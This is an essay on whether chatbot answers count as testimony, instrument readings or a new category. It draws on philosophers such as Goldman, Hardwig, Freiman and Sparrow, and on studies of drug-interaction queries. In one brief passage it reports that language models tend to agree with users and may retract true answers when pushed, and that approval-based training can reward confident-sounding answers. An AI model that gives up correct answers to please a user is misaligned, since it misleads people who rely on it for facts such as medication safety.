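# AI outputs as testimony and the justification of believing machines

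## What does it mean to believe something because a machine said it?

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Part of it concerns testimony, which here means anyone telling others that something is so, whether in court or in ordinary conversation. Another part concerns instruments, and asks why a person who reads 19 degrees on a thermometer may believe that it is 19 degrees. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from enormous quantities of text how to produce more of it) fit neither category neatly, because they are machines that produce sentences, as people do, on nearly any subject.

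According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, about healthcare every day, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so in any given week. These are the company's own counts, in a document that also argues for its preferred health policies, and people who ask don't necessarily believe the answers. Some users do act on them, though. In one of OpenAI's stories, a man in Seattle with a rare clotting disease had ChatGPT go through his medication list and learned from it about kidney risks and possible interactions between his drugs.

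### One sentence from four sources

Suppose a woman who takes one medicine every day wants to add another for a week. She asks a pharmacist whether she can take the two together, reads the leaflet in the box, types both names into an interaction checker of the kind hospitals use, and asks a chatbot. All four give her the same true sentence: "You can take these two together." What would make it reasonable for her to believe it in each case?

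The pharmacist has studied the subject, can look at her other prescriptions and will answer a follow-up question. The leaflet can't do any of that, but people at the manufacturer wrote it and the company put its name on it. The checker looks up the pair of drugs in a database that experts maintain and applies fixed rules, so nobody composes an answer for her. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that such software performs perfectly on the interactions its database contains. That doesn't cover interactions missing from the database, so a result of "no interaction" means only that the database lists none.

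The chatbot has no such table, and its answers can differ a good deal from the checker's. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ran the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients through both, and told ChatGPT-5 to report only major or contraindicated combinations. The model produced 726 alerts. The checker put 80 of those in its two most serious categories and listed no interaction for 349.

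It is safer to read this study as a sign of wide disagreement than as a measurement of error, and it doesn't show that the chatbot was wrong 349 times. The researchers compared the chatbot with the checker without assuming the checker was right, and they left deliberate combinations, such as two blood-pressure drugs, out of the checker's count. The model dates from September 2025 and worked without web search. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the checker found a median of zero interactions per patient, yet also that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction.

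The results are quite different on an easier task, where the questions concern one drug at a time rather than a list of eight. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026) compared chatbot answers to four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs with a specialist centre's fact sheets, and found an average accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. So a chatbot's reliability, meaning the share of its outputs that are true, is meaningful only for a stated class of questions.

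### Belief, knowledge and justification

To believe something is to take it to be true. In Plato's *Meno*, as Long, in *Epistemic Justification*, recounts, Socrates asks what one must add to a true belief to get knowledge. The standard answer is good reasons: a person knows that something is so if she believes it, it is true, and she has good enough reasons for believing it. (Since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, most philosophers have thought that this is not quite sufficient, because a well-supported belief can still be true by luck.)

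Philosophers call the "good reasons" part justification. A belief can be true without being justified, as when the woman settles the matter by tossing a coin and happens to be right. It can also be justified but false, as when she believes a careful pharmacist who has made a rare mistake.

A belief can also lose its justification. *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who takes a spoonful from a bowl labelled "sugar" and discovers from the taste of the coffee that the bowl held salt. The taste is a defeater, information that removes the justification a belief had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the work of the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished defeaters that rebut from defeaters that undercut. A doctor who warns the woman against the combination rebuts what the pharmacist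 told her. If she finds instead that the leaflet belongs to a different box, that undercuts her belief. The combination may well be safe, but the leaflet no longer gives her any reason to think so.

Chatbots often give users undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that an answer is reliable. When Blotske and colleagues asked three older models the same questions about medicines nine times, the answers often changed between runs. A user who sees this happen learns something about how far to rely on the answer, but nothing about the medicines themselves.

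Epistemologists disagree mainly about what makes a reason good enough. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what lies within the believer's own perspective, typically on reasons she could cite on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* presents this as the claim that two people who are exactly alike internally are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this and hold that facts the believer has no access to can affect whether her belief is justified.

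The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that ways of forming beliefs that everyone considers bad, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, tend to produce errors, while seeing, remembering and sound reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process need not be perfect, and he declined to say how reliable it must be. The believer also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence thirty years ago and has forgotten the evidence may still be justified, even if she can't say why she believes it.

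Suppose twins type the medicines question into two apps that look the same. One app runs on a well-tested system, and the other on a shoddy one that happens to be right today. Neither twin knows anything about either system. An internalist has to say that both twins are justified or that neither is. A reliabilist can say that only the first is justified, and may add that the second has an excuse, because nobody could blame her for believing what she read even though her belief is unjustified.

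The classic objection to this comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. His character Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is plainly unjustified, because from Norman's perspective it is no better than a hunch. Someone who believes a chatbot merely because text appeared on the screen is in much the same position, however reliable the chatbot is.

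Externalists also appeal to cases, such as Amia Srinivasan's example of a young woman of Arab descent who comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right, but she can't say why she believes it, because she picked up subtle cues without noticing. Srinivasan holds that she knows, which is hard to accept if knowledge requires reasons one can cite. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, credits externalism with explaining why justified beliefs are likely to be true, but faults it for neglecting the believer's perspective. Both points seem right, and both matter to a woman with two boxes of pills, who needs a reliable answer and some way of telling that it is reliable.

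Goldman admitted a difficulty that is more serious for machines than for eyesight. Reliability is a property of types of process, and any single belief falls under many types. The woman's belief could be classed as "believing a chatbot", "believing this chatbot about drug interactions", or "believing this chatbot, with web search switched on, about two common drugs". The share of true beliefs may differ for each type, and the theory doesn't specify which type counts. Goldman also decided, with some hesitation, that the process includes only what happens inside the believer. On that reading, the process to assess is her habit of accepting what chatbots tell her. The machine's accuracy matters because it determines how often that habit leads to a true belief.

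### How a chatbot's answer comes about

Whether that habit is good depends on what the machine does. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe how such a machine is built in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. It is first trained on very large datasets, then fine-tuned through supervised and reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. This trains the program to predict likely wording. It learns truths indirectly, because much of what people write about medicines is true, and predicting such writing well requires storing a lot of its content. Marchal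 and colleagues call the result parametric knowledge. Where the texts agree on a mistake, however, the same training makes the program more likely to repeat it.

A program in this state continues texts but is not much use for answering questions, so developers train it on sample answers and then on ratings. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot's parameters so that it gives answers the second model would score highly. This stage trains the chatbot to produce answers that raters approve of. These are often true, because a rater who knows pharmacology and has time to look things up will approve of true answers, but a hurried rater may simply prefer the answer that sounds more confident.

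For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the rater. A computer can verify a sum or run a piece of code, and training on such checks does reward correct results. Advice about medicines can rarely be checked this way. Marchal and colleagues report that for such subjects, developers can have another language model grade the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. This training rewards true answers only to the extent that the rubric and the grader do.

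The company that runs the service usually places its own instructions to the model before the woman's question. She normally doesn't see these instructions, which cover matters such as tone, forbidden topics and when to recommend a doctor. Some of them may make the answer more accurate, but their purpose is to carry out the company's policy.

Current systems can also search the web, consult databases and run programs before they answer, and many write out intermediate reasoning steps that the user can read at least in part. Searching most resembles a pharmacist checking a reference book, because the answer can then draw on a page about these two medicines, though its quality depends on that page. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025), a test with Thai questions about drugs, Copilot's references included the website of Britain's National Health Service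 and Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. ChatGPT and Gemini gave no references.

Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer GPT-5 models are more likely to browse for recent research, ask follow-up questions, hedge, and send people to a professional. These behaviors mix two aims, truth and prudence, in one product. Browsing and asking questions serve truth, as does hedging if the hedges appear where errors are likely. Sending people to a professional is prudent, and would be good policy even for a system that was never wrong.

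The system then builds its answer piece by piece from the probabilities, usually with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get two different answers. It also produces fluent sentences when the relevant information is missing, a failure known as confabulation or hallucination.

### Depending on others

The woman mostly can't check for herself, and she couldn't before there were chatbots. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He holds that such beliefs can be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for them. The person may never have done the inquiry, may lack the talent for it, and may not even understand the other's evidence. Hardwig argues that if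 this made people irrational, the members of a culture would become less rational as the culture learned more, which is absurd.

He reaches the unpopular conclusion that a rational layperson usually ought not to make up her own mind on matters where there are experts. She may refuse to defer, but mainly because of something about the expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for a colleague. A chatbot's training for approval raises a similar worry, even if nobody involved is acting in bad faith.

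Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper of 1983 with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known where a given number in it came from. Either these people can know things at second hand, without the evidence, or the group knows what no member of it does. Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers. (Whether B needs positive reasons to trust A at all, or may trust by default until something speaks against it, divides reductionists about testimony from anti-reductionists.)

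Marchal and colleagues extend Hardwig's point to AI systems, some of which already draw on other AI systems. The extension is natural, but Hardwig required that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. The pharmacist relies on a reference work, its editors rely on published trials, and somebody ran those trials. The leaflet and the checker trace back to much the same evidence. The chatbot's sentence probably derives from those trials too, through its training text or a web page it retrieved. But it may equally derive from forum posts, raters' preferences and a company's instructions, and the woman cannot easily find out which of these sources determined the wording she got.

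## Is a machine's output testimony or an instrument reading?

A pharmacist who says "You can take these two together" gives testimony. A thermometer gives an instrument reading, which people believe because it varies reliably with the temperature, not because anyone vouches for it. Philosophers have put chatbot outputs in both categories and have proposed several new ones. They disagree partly about chatbots and partly about testimony, whose definition was disputed long before ChatGPT.

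### Four definitions of testimony

C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book started much of the modern debate, held that a person testifies when she offers a statement as evidence for its own truth, has the competence or authority to make it, and addresses people who need evidence on an unsettled question. The woman with two medicines certainly has an unsettled question, and whether the chatbot has the competence depends on the class of questions. But people offer evidence on purpose, and a program that produces likely text doesn't obviously do that. Coady did extend his notion to documents. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that he counted a private diary as testimony, although its author may have meant nobody to read it. This extension doesn't clearly cover chatbots, because a person wrote the diary.

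On Elizabeth Fricker's simpler definition, to testify is to assert, which means telling someone something and being responsible for its truth. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote her as denying that thermometers, fuel gauges or tree rings testify. She calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements. The chatbot's sentence would be fake testimony too, unless machines can assert things. Yet Fricker doesn't think a traveller loses anything on discovering that an airport announcement is automatic, because what matters to her is that it relays something known. That is a reasonable view of departure times, which airline staff know, but it is much less obviously true of a chatbot's answer, which may state something nobody has ever known.

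Jennifer Lackey gives two conditions for testimony, either of which is enough. A speaker testifies if she reasonably intends to convey some information through the content of what she communicates. An act of communication is also testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information, so Sylvia Plath's diaries can be testimony to readers she never had in mind. This second condition seems to fit chatbots well, because the woman reasonably takes "You can take these two together" to convey that she can.

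But Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come only from persons (a word she uses broadly enough to include animals), because persons have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the rest of her view. The hearer's half of her account doesn't require an intention to inform, and she allows that teachers can testify to things they don't believe. Freiman and Miller credit the philosopher Billy Wheeler with asking why, then, an instrument can't testify.

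*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) summarises Richard Moran's assurance view, on which a hearer is justified in believing a speaker because the speaker has given his word. By telling her something, he makes himself a guarantor of its truth, and this assurance isn't evidence in the way an instrument reading is. The pharmacist gives her word that the combination is safe. Nobody gives their word for the chatbot's sentence, because nobody considered it before it appeared, so the chatbot fails this test for testimony more clearly than any other. How much that matters depends on whether the view is right. Álvarez and Espinosa object that speakers sometimes deceive or misunderstand, so it is hard to see why an assurance alone should justify belief.

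Most of these failures result from the chatbot's supposed lack of intentions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts this lack only as a presumption about current systems, noting that some philosophers already attribute mental states to language models. If those philosophers are right, the chatbot might pass several of the tests as currently defined.

### Believing an instrument

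The alternative is to treat the chatbot as an instrument. Ernest Sosa treats even human testimony that way. In his view, a speaker's words and a gauge's needle both indicate the truth with law-like regularity, and people rely on both without inspecting the mechanism. According to *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024), the instrument must then be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming that it is, such as its past successes or someone's recommendation.

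Sanford Goldberg distinguishes relying on people from relying on instruments. Suppose a father reads 38.2°C on a thermometer. The manufacturer vouches for the thermometer in general, but nobody vouches for that particular reading, so the father's belief is only as good as his own grounds for relying on the device. But if a woman tells him that the clinic is open, his belief also depends on her, and her carelessness can undermine its justification even if he has done nothing wrong.

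Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a constable who wants to know how his wife is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the reply "She's fine" comes back the same way. These messengers testify, even though they vouch only for the accuracy of the relay and not for the wife's health. The story shows that a testifier needn't vouch for the content of her message, but it leaves open whether someone in the chain must, since the wife herself knows how she is.

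Freiman and Miller also object to Sosa that perfectly reliable instruments don't exist. Even the best atomic clocks run at slightly different rates, so the keepers of standard time average them and recalibrate the ones that drift. Iizuka thinks this does little harm, because someone who sees a clock read six seconds past 1:55 usually believes only that it is about 1:55. The hands of a clock don't state anything, so they can't be true or false, and the user has to turn their position into a belief by a rule. She therefore needs the clock to be stable, meaning that its output keeps a constant relation to the world. Iizuka's own clock is ten minutes fast, which is harmless to an owner who subtracts ten, but nobody could learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

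The chatbot doesn't fit this account well. A thermometer reading is a sign, and one rule for interpreting it covers every temperature, so a user who has checked the thermometer at a few points can rely on it at the others. The chatbot's sentence already states that the woman can take the two medicines together, so she can believe or disbelieve it without such a rule. Freiman therefore holds that theories of instruments, which are about signs and indicators, don't capture beliefs of this kind.

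The fact that a chatbot produces sentences is, by itself, a weak objection to treating its output as an instrument reading, because a digital thermometer that displays "19°C" also comes close to producing a sentence. A stronger objection is that the chatbot's sentences cover nearly any subject, and checking its answers about one cancer drug doesn't calibrate it for two blood-pressure drugs, let alone for tax law. Its answers also vary from one run to the next, at least judging by the older models that Blotske and colleagues tested.

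### Categories in between

Freiman and Miller propose a category called quasi-testimony. They start with the example of an airport gate announcement. If an employee makes an assertion by announcing a gate over the loudspeaker, they see no good reason to deny that a computer makes one when it produces the same words over the same loudspeaker for the same purpose. They count a machine's linguistic output as quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if people designed and built the machine to produce this output in a way that feels sufficiently like testimony to the recipient and conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in that context.

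A gate announcement qualifies as quasi-testimony, and so does the date printed on a photograph. An MRI scan doesn't, because it isn't linguistic, and neither does a measurement that somebody has to interpret. When an output qualifies, the recipient can not only predict that it will be true but also expect it to be true in the way one expects things of people. Freiman and Miller call this attitude quasi-trust.

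The prefix "quasi" marks four differences from human speech. Machines don't make assertions playfully, they follow a script within one context, they make mistakes no person would make (a motorist once got a bill of 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol), and they have no moral worth. Freiman and Miller expected these differences to last as long as machines were digital computers running code, but two of them haven't, because chatbots write jokes and love songs and move between subjects without a script. Freiman and Miller accepted that the notion would need rethinking if this happened.

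Álvarez and Espinosa argue that quasi-testimony doesn't fit generative AI. One can trace an airport recording back to people who decided on its wording, but nobody can predict exactly what a chatbot will produce, so they don't see how its output could be subject to the norm of testimony. The definition of quasi-testimony supports them, since it requires that people designed the machine to produce *this* output, and no developer designed the sentence about the two medicines. A defender could loosen the condition and reply that developers designed the chatbot to give true answers in general, but that is only partly true, because much of its training rewards answers that raters like. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, instead accepts AI testimony outright and uses an argument about deception to contend that quasi-testimony is an unnecessary category.

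Freiman has since proposed two further terms, one of which is "technology-based belief". Such a belief comes from a non-human source, like a belief from an instrument, but its content is expressed in natural language, like that of a belief from testimony. Iizuka fairly objects that this is only a rough sketch and doesn't explain when such beliefs are justified.

The other term, AI-testimony, is more exact and has three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the recipient infer one. An AI must have generated the proposition and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must also feel similar to receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree. The sentence in the woman's chat window meets all three. A defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach the pads doesn't, because people composed it in advance. A text message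 from Freiman's brother that a phone reads aloud doesn't either, because it is the brother's testimony.

Freiman's definition of *knowing* something by AI-testimony uses the same conditions and adds only that the proposition must be true. A chatbot that made up its answer and happened to be right would satisfy this. So the definition may pick out a kind of source, but it doesn't settle when anyone knows something from it.

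Bell offers a case that the definition wrongly leaves out. A student gets essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union from several chatbots, picks one and hands it in as her own. The professor realizes she didn't write it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The professor seems to have learned this from an AI, even though a human chose and submitted the text.

### Starting from the user

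Christopher Green argues that machine testimony is genuine testimony. Suppose one person learns from a friend that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president of the United States, and another learns it from a machine. Green argues that if their beliefs have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same cognitive ability and feel the same, then either both are testimonial or neither is. The belief from the friend clearly is, so he concludes that the belief from the machine is too, and that it doesn't need a separate category.

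The argument depends mostly on the premise about epistemic status. Someone who accepts the assurance view will reply that the friend gave his word and the machine didn't, so the two beliefs differ in status however similar they feel. The similarity can also disappear when people learn that the source was a machine. A traveller who discovers that the gate announcement was automatic will still go to the gate, but a patient who discovers that the "pharmacist" on the telephone was a language model may well want to ask someone else.

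Iizuka sorts beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. A recipient who takes it at face value, as coming from a source that tries to tell the truth, regards the source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments. According to a possibly untrue story, shortly before the Great Depression the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares and concluded that it was time to sell.

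In one of Iizuka's everyday translation examples, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing, or for losing a lawsuit. A user who knows this tendency can substitute the right word, much as the owner of the fast clock subtracts ten minutes. It would be disrespectful to treat a friend's words this way, and rude to keep asking him the same question in slightly different forms. Few people worry about being disrespectful or rude to a chatbot, and its millions of users can pool what they learn about its tendencies.

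It is less clear how this helps with the two medicines. Knowing that a chatbot mixes up two terms gives a rule for correcting it. Knowing that it is sometimes wrong about interactions gives none, because a mistaken "yes" looks like any other "yes". The woman has to take the sentence at face value or leave it, and Iizuka has a small model of this choice. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement she accepts is true equals

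*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the user accepts are true (0.54 / 0.58). So a good judge can get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. But someone who knows nothing about medicines might judge correctly only half the time, and then 60% of the claims they accept are true, the same as the chatbot's own accuracy. Iizuka doesn't claim to know how well people filter AI outputs.

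Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2025) argues that people treat chatbots as informants rather than mere sources of information, a distinction from Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker (a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker). An informant tells people things, whereas people can only read things off a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. They check a thermometer's calibration but don't argue with it. With chatbots, people object to answers, treat "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction, and get annoyed at evasions. Petruzella argues that people are inconsistent if they treat chatbots as informants about facts but dismiss out of hand whatever a chatbot outputs about its own inner states. The claim about behaviour covers only ordinary conversational use, and Petruzella admits that the evidence for it falls short of formal social science.

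The description seems right, but it describes users. Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old British woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she assumed that a person at the company's headquarters handled them. Her politeness didn't make the search engine an informant. A chatbot's retraction is also less reliable than a pharmacist's, since language models tend to agree with their users and may withdraw a true answer as well as a false one when users push back.

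Bell proposes that we stop looking for the right category and reason about a chatbot *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists use one system to model another. This leaves the definitions of testimony alone and accepts that chatbots don't meet them. Bell adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The human and the machine must share observable features, such as a track record. In humans, those features must cause or ground the property of interest, such as being the better of two sources to rely on. And there must be no known difference that would break this connection in the machine. People choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and the consensus among experts, so Bell concludes that people can choose between two AI systems in much the same way.

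This is sensible for track records. Consensus is a worse example, because it counts in favour of human experts only if they reached their views at least partly independently, and chatbots may have learned from the same texts. Bell also concedes that the method gives at most indirect help with questions that depend on how a system works inside. One of Bell's examples is the question of which features a language model must have for its outputs to justify beliefs, which is very close to what the woman needs to know.

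### Four hard cases

Suppose the father's thermometer reads out 38.2 degrees in a synthetic voice. On Freiman and Miller's definition, the voice probably makes the reading quasi-testimony. It is unclear whether the reading meets Freiman's conditions. An AI must have generated the proposition, which seems to require more than a sensor and a speaker. But Freiman also counts a bot that answers with the World Health Organization's vaccination figures, and that bot may do little more than insert a figure into a sentence. For Iizuka, the answer depends on how the father treats the thermometer. If he knows that it runs half a degree high and subtracts the difference, he is treating it as an instrument, even though it speaks. The voice doesn't change why he should believe the number, which counts against any classification that depends on how an output feels.

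The same words on a departures board can have different origins. If an airline employee typed in "Gate 14", the board passes on her testimony. If software assigned the gate, nobody thought the flight would leave from gate 14 until the board displayed it. Only the message produced by software could be AI-testimony. A traveller can't see which kind she is reading, but she hardly needs to, because either way the airport sends the aircraft and the staff to the gate on the board.

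The woman could use a translation app to ask a pharmacist in Tokyo her question. The answer about the medicines is the pharmacist's testimony, and the app delivers it, as the paperboy delivers the news. But nobody has told her that the English words mean what the pharmacist said. For that, she relies on the app as an instrument. Iizuka reports that language models sometimes turn a sentence with a complicated negation into its opposite. So her belief depends on both a person and a device, and a translation error can make it false even if the pharmacist was right.

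Something similar happens when a chatbot quotes a page from a national health service. If the quotation is exact, the health service's own testimony reaches the woman through the machine. But the machine selected the page and the sentence, and it may have left out the next line, about people with kidney disease. (Bell's student did the reverse, selecting a machine's words.) If the chatbot paraphrases, it also chooses the wording, and she can't treat the answer as the health service's without opening the page. A link lets her do that, which is an advantage over an answer without one.

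### What depends on the label

If the chatbot's answer is testimony, an anti-reductionist can hold that the woman may believe it by default, unless there is reason to doubt it. If it is an instrument reading, Sosa and Goldberg both hold that she needs grounds for relying on the instrument. A reductionist requires such grounds in either case, so on this view the classification doesn't affect whether she may trust the answer by default.

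Whether an output counts as testimony or an instrument reading also affects what counts as a defeater and how a person should respond to it. Evidence of a motive to deceive undercuts testimony but doesn't apply directly to a thermometer, which can be faulty but not insincere. The maker's motives can still matter. Freiman and Miller mention that car manufacturers set speedometers to show more than the true speed, for safety and liability reasons. A driver who learns this keeps using the speedometer and subtracts a little from the reading. A chatbot user who learns that the chatbot's training rewarded pleasing answers has found something more like a witness's bias, which she can't correct by subtracting a known amount.

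One difference between testimony and an instrument reading is whom the recipient can challenge. If a customer asks a pharmacist "Are you sure?", the pharmacist owes her an answer and can lose her trust by giving a careless one. Nobody challenges a thermometer, though people do complain to its maker. Goldberg thinks people treat computers the same way, blaming the programmer or their own use of the program when a computer gives false information. A chatbot responds to a challenge, sometimes with reasons that the user can check. But the response comes from the same process as the original answer, and Álvarez and Espinosa point out that losing credibility isn't a problem for the chatbot, though it might create a liability problem for the company.

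## Can a machine assert anything?

Under Elizabeth Fricker's definition of testimony, a chatbot testifies only if it can make assertions, which takes more than producing true sentences. Williams and Bayne point out in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone says something true and understands it, but doesn't assert it. An assertion presents a claim as true, and others can hold the speaker accountable for it.

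### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can do this. In steps, the argument is roughly:

1. To assert something is to perform an action, and whoever performs it becomes responsible for defending the claim.
2. Machines can't be responsible for their actions.
3. So machines can't assert anything.
4. A sentence that nobody has asserted gives people no reason, by itself, to believe what it says.
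5. So a machine's output gives people a reason for belief only if some person vouches for it, which means taking responsibility for its truth.

The idea that assertion carries responsibility comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He thinks that understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says an object is made wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and can't also say it is made of aluminium. She is also committed to acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says "The house is on fire", but isn't going to grab a favourite toy and run. Brandom concludes that the child can't really mean it.

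Most writers on the ethics of AI accept that machines can't be responsible for their actions. Sparrow and Flenady accept this because they think it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and we recognise remorse and suffering in faces and bodies. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reason is controversial, but the argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

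The testimony gap arises when nobody is in a position to vouch for a machine's outputs. Suppose a hospital makes a doctor answer for a diagnostic system whose outputs she can't check. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for claims she could never have vouched for. But Sparrow and Flenady think that if no one vouches for the outputs, they are worthless as evidence.

One could accept the link between speech and responsibility and still reject the conclusion. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady in effect deny that chatbots speak, while someone who is sure that chatbots make claims will broaden the notion of responsibility.

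Assertion probably doesn't require *moral* responsibility either. Williams and Bayne describe a toddler who, when a parent asks what she did today, says "zoo!" Nobody would hold her morally responsible for a false answer, yet the parent learns that she went to the zoo. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the parent merely infers this from a noise that toddlers tend to make after visiting zoos. This would make their view consistent, but they would also be conceding that one can learn a good deal from a speaker who isn't a moral agent.

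### What the parrot's squawk is good for

Brandom describes a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot has made a claim, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. At most it works as a measuring instrument. But he accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the parrot, because squawks and red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. They add that when a person reports something red, we can use *what she says* as a premise in our own reasoning, whereas the parrot gives us only the fact that its squawk correlates with red things.

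This difference seems to amount to a single step of inference. Once a listener has inferred from the squawk that something in the room is red, she holds that belief herself and can conclude from it that something in the room is coloured. Likewise, if the woman with two medicines had good evidence that the chatbot's answers about pairs of common drugs are nearly always true, she could infer that this answer is probably true too and plan her week around it. If she wants a justified belief about her medicines, a reliable correlation and good evidence of it seem to be enough. Tree rings give us reason to believe that a tree is 200 years old, even though nobody vouches for them.

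Sparrow and Flenady would say that the person who relies on the rings is responsible even here. They allow that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that the outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. But if the user can vouch for the machine herself, "a person must vouch for the machine" means little more than "a person must have grounds for relying on it", which every reductionist about testimony already believed.

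The parrot is also a poor model of how we judge a chatbot's reliability. We can record that the parrot squawks "That is red!" in front of red things without knowing what the words mean, so a bell would serve as well. A chatbot hardly ever produces the same sentence twice, so its track record is a record of how often its sentences are *true*, and we can't compile it without reading them as claims. Sparrow and Flenady hold that the outputs have no conceptual content at all. They can say that the reader supplies the content, but then the reader is using what the sentence says, which was supposed to happen only with testimony.

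They also remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to stop. Stopping is a bad place to draw the line, since driverless cars, which the same paper mentions, can do it. But they are right that correlation can't provide responsibility. Suppose the woman's doctor passes on the chatbot's answer and she challenges him. If he replies "the machine said so", he has offered an excuse rather than a justification, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher John McDowell. To justify what he told her, he would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable.

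### Functions and sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach the same conclusion about current chatbots but leave more room for future ones. On their account, a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function (roughly, they serve to represent how things are) and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

A language model that has had only its first stage of training doesn't meet the requirement about function. That stage rewards only the prediction of likely wording, so the function of the model's outputs is to be probable. When they are true, it is because true sentences are often probable. But Butlin and Viebahn think that models later fine-tuned for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (roughly, sticking to the evidence supplied), may produce outputs whose function is to be true.

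How strong a chatbot's descriptive function is depends on whether its developers rewarded approval or correct results. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) also draws this distinction. A chatbot could easily have a descriptive function when it does sums and a much weaker one when it gives advice about medicines.

As Williams and Bayne explain it, the sanctions requirement has three conditions: people must be able to track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first, because people can and do record how often chatbots are right. Some may meet the second, because human ratings shape their behaviour during fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn think that no chatbot meets the third.

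So retraining doesn't count as a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, but it seems wrong to say that the users have sanctioned it, or that it asserts anything. Retraining a chatbot after complaints looks much the same. Losing users doesn't count either, since that is bad for the company but not, as far as anyone can tell, for the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, for anything to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

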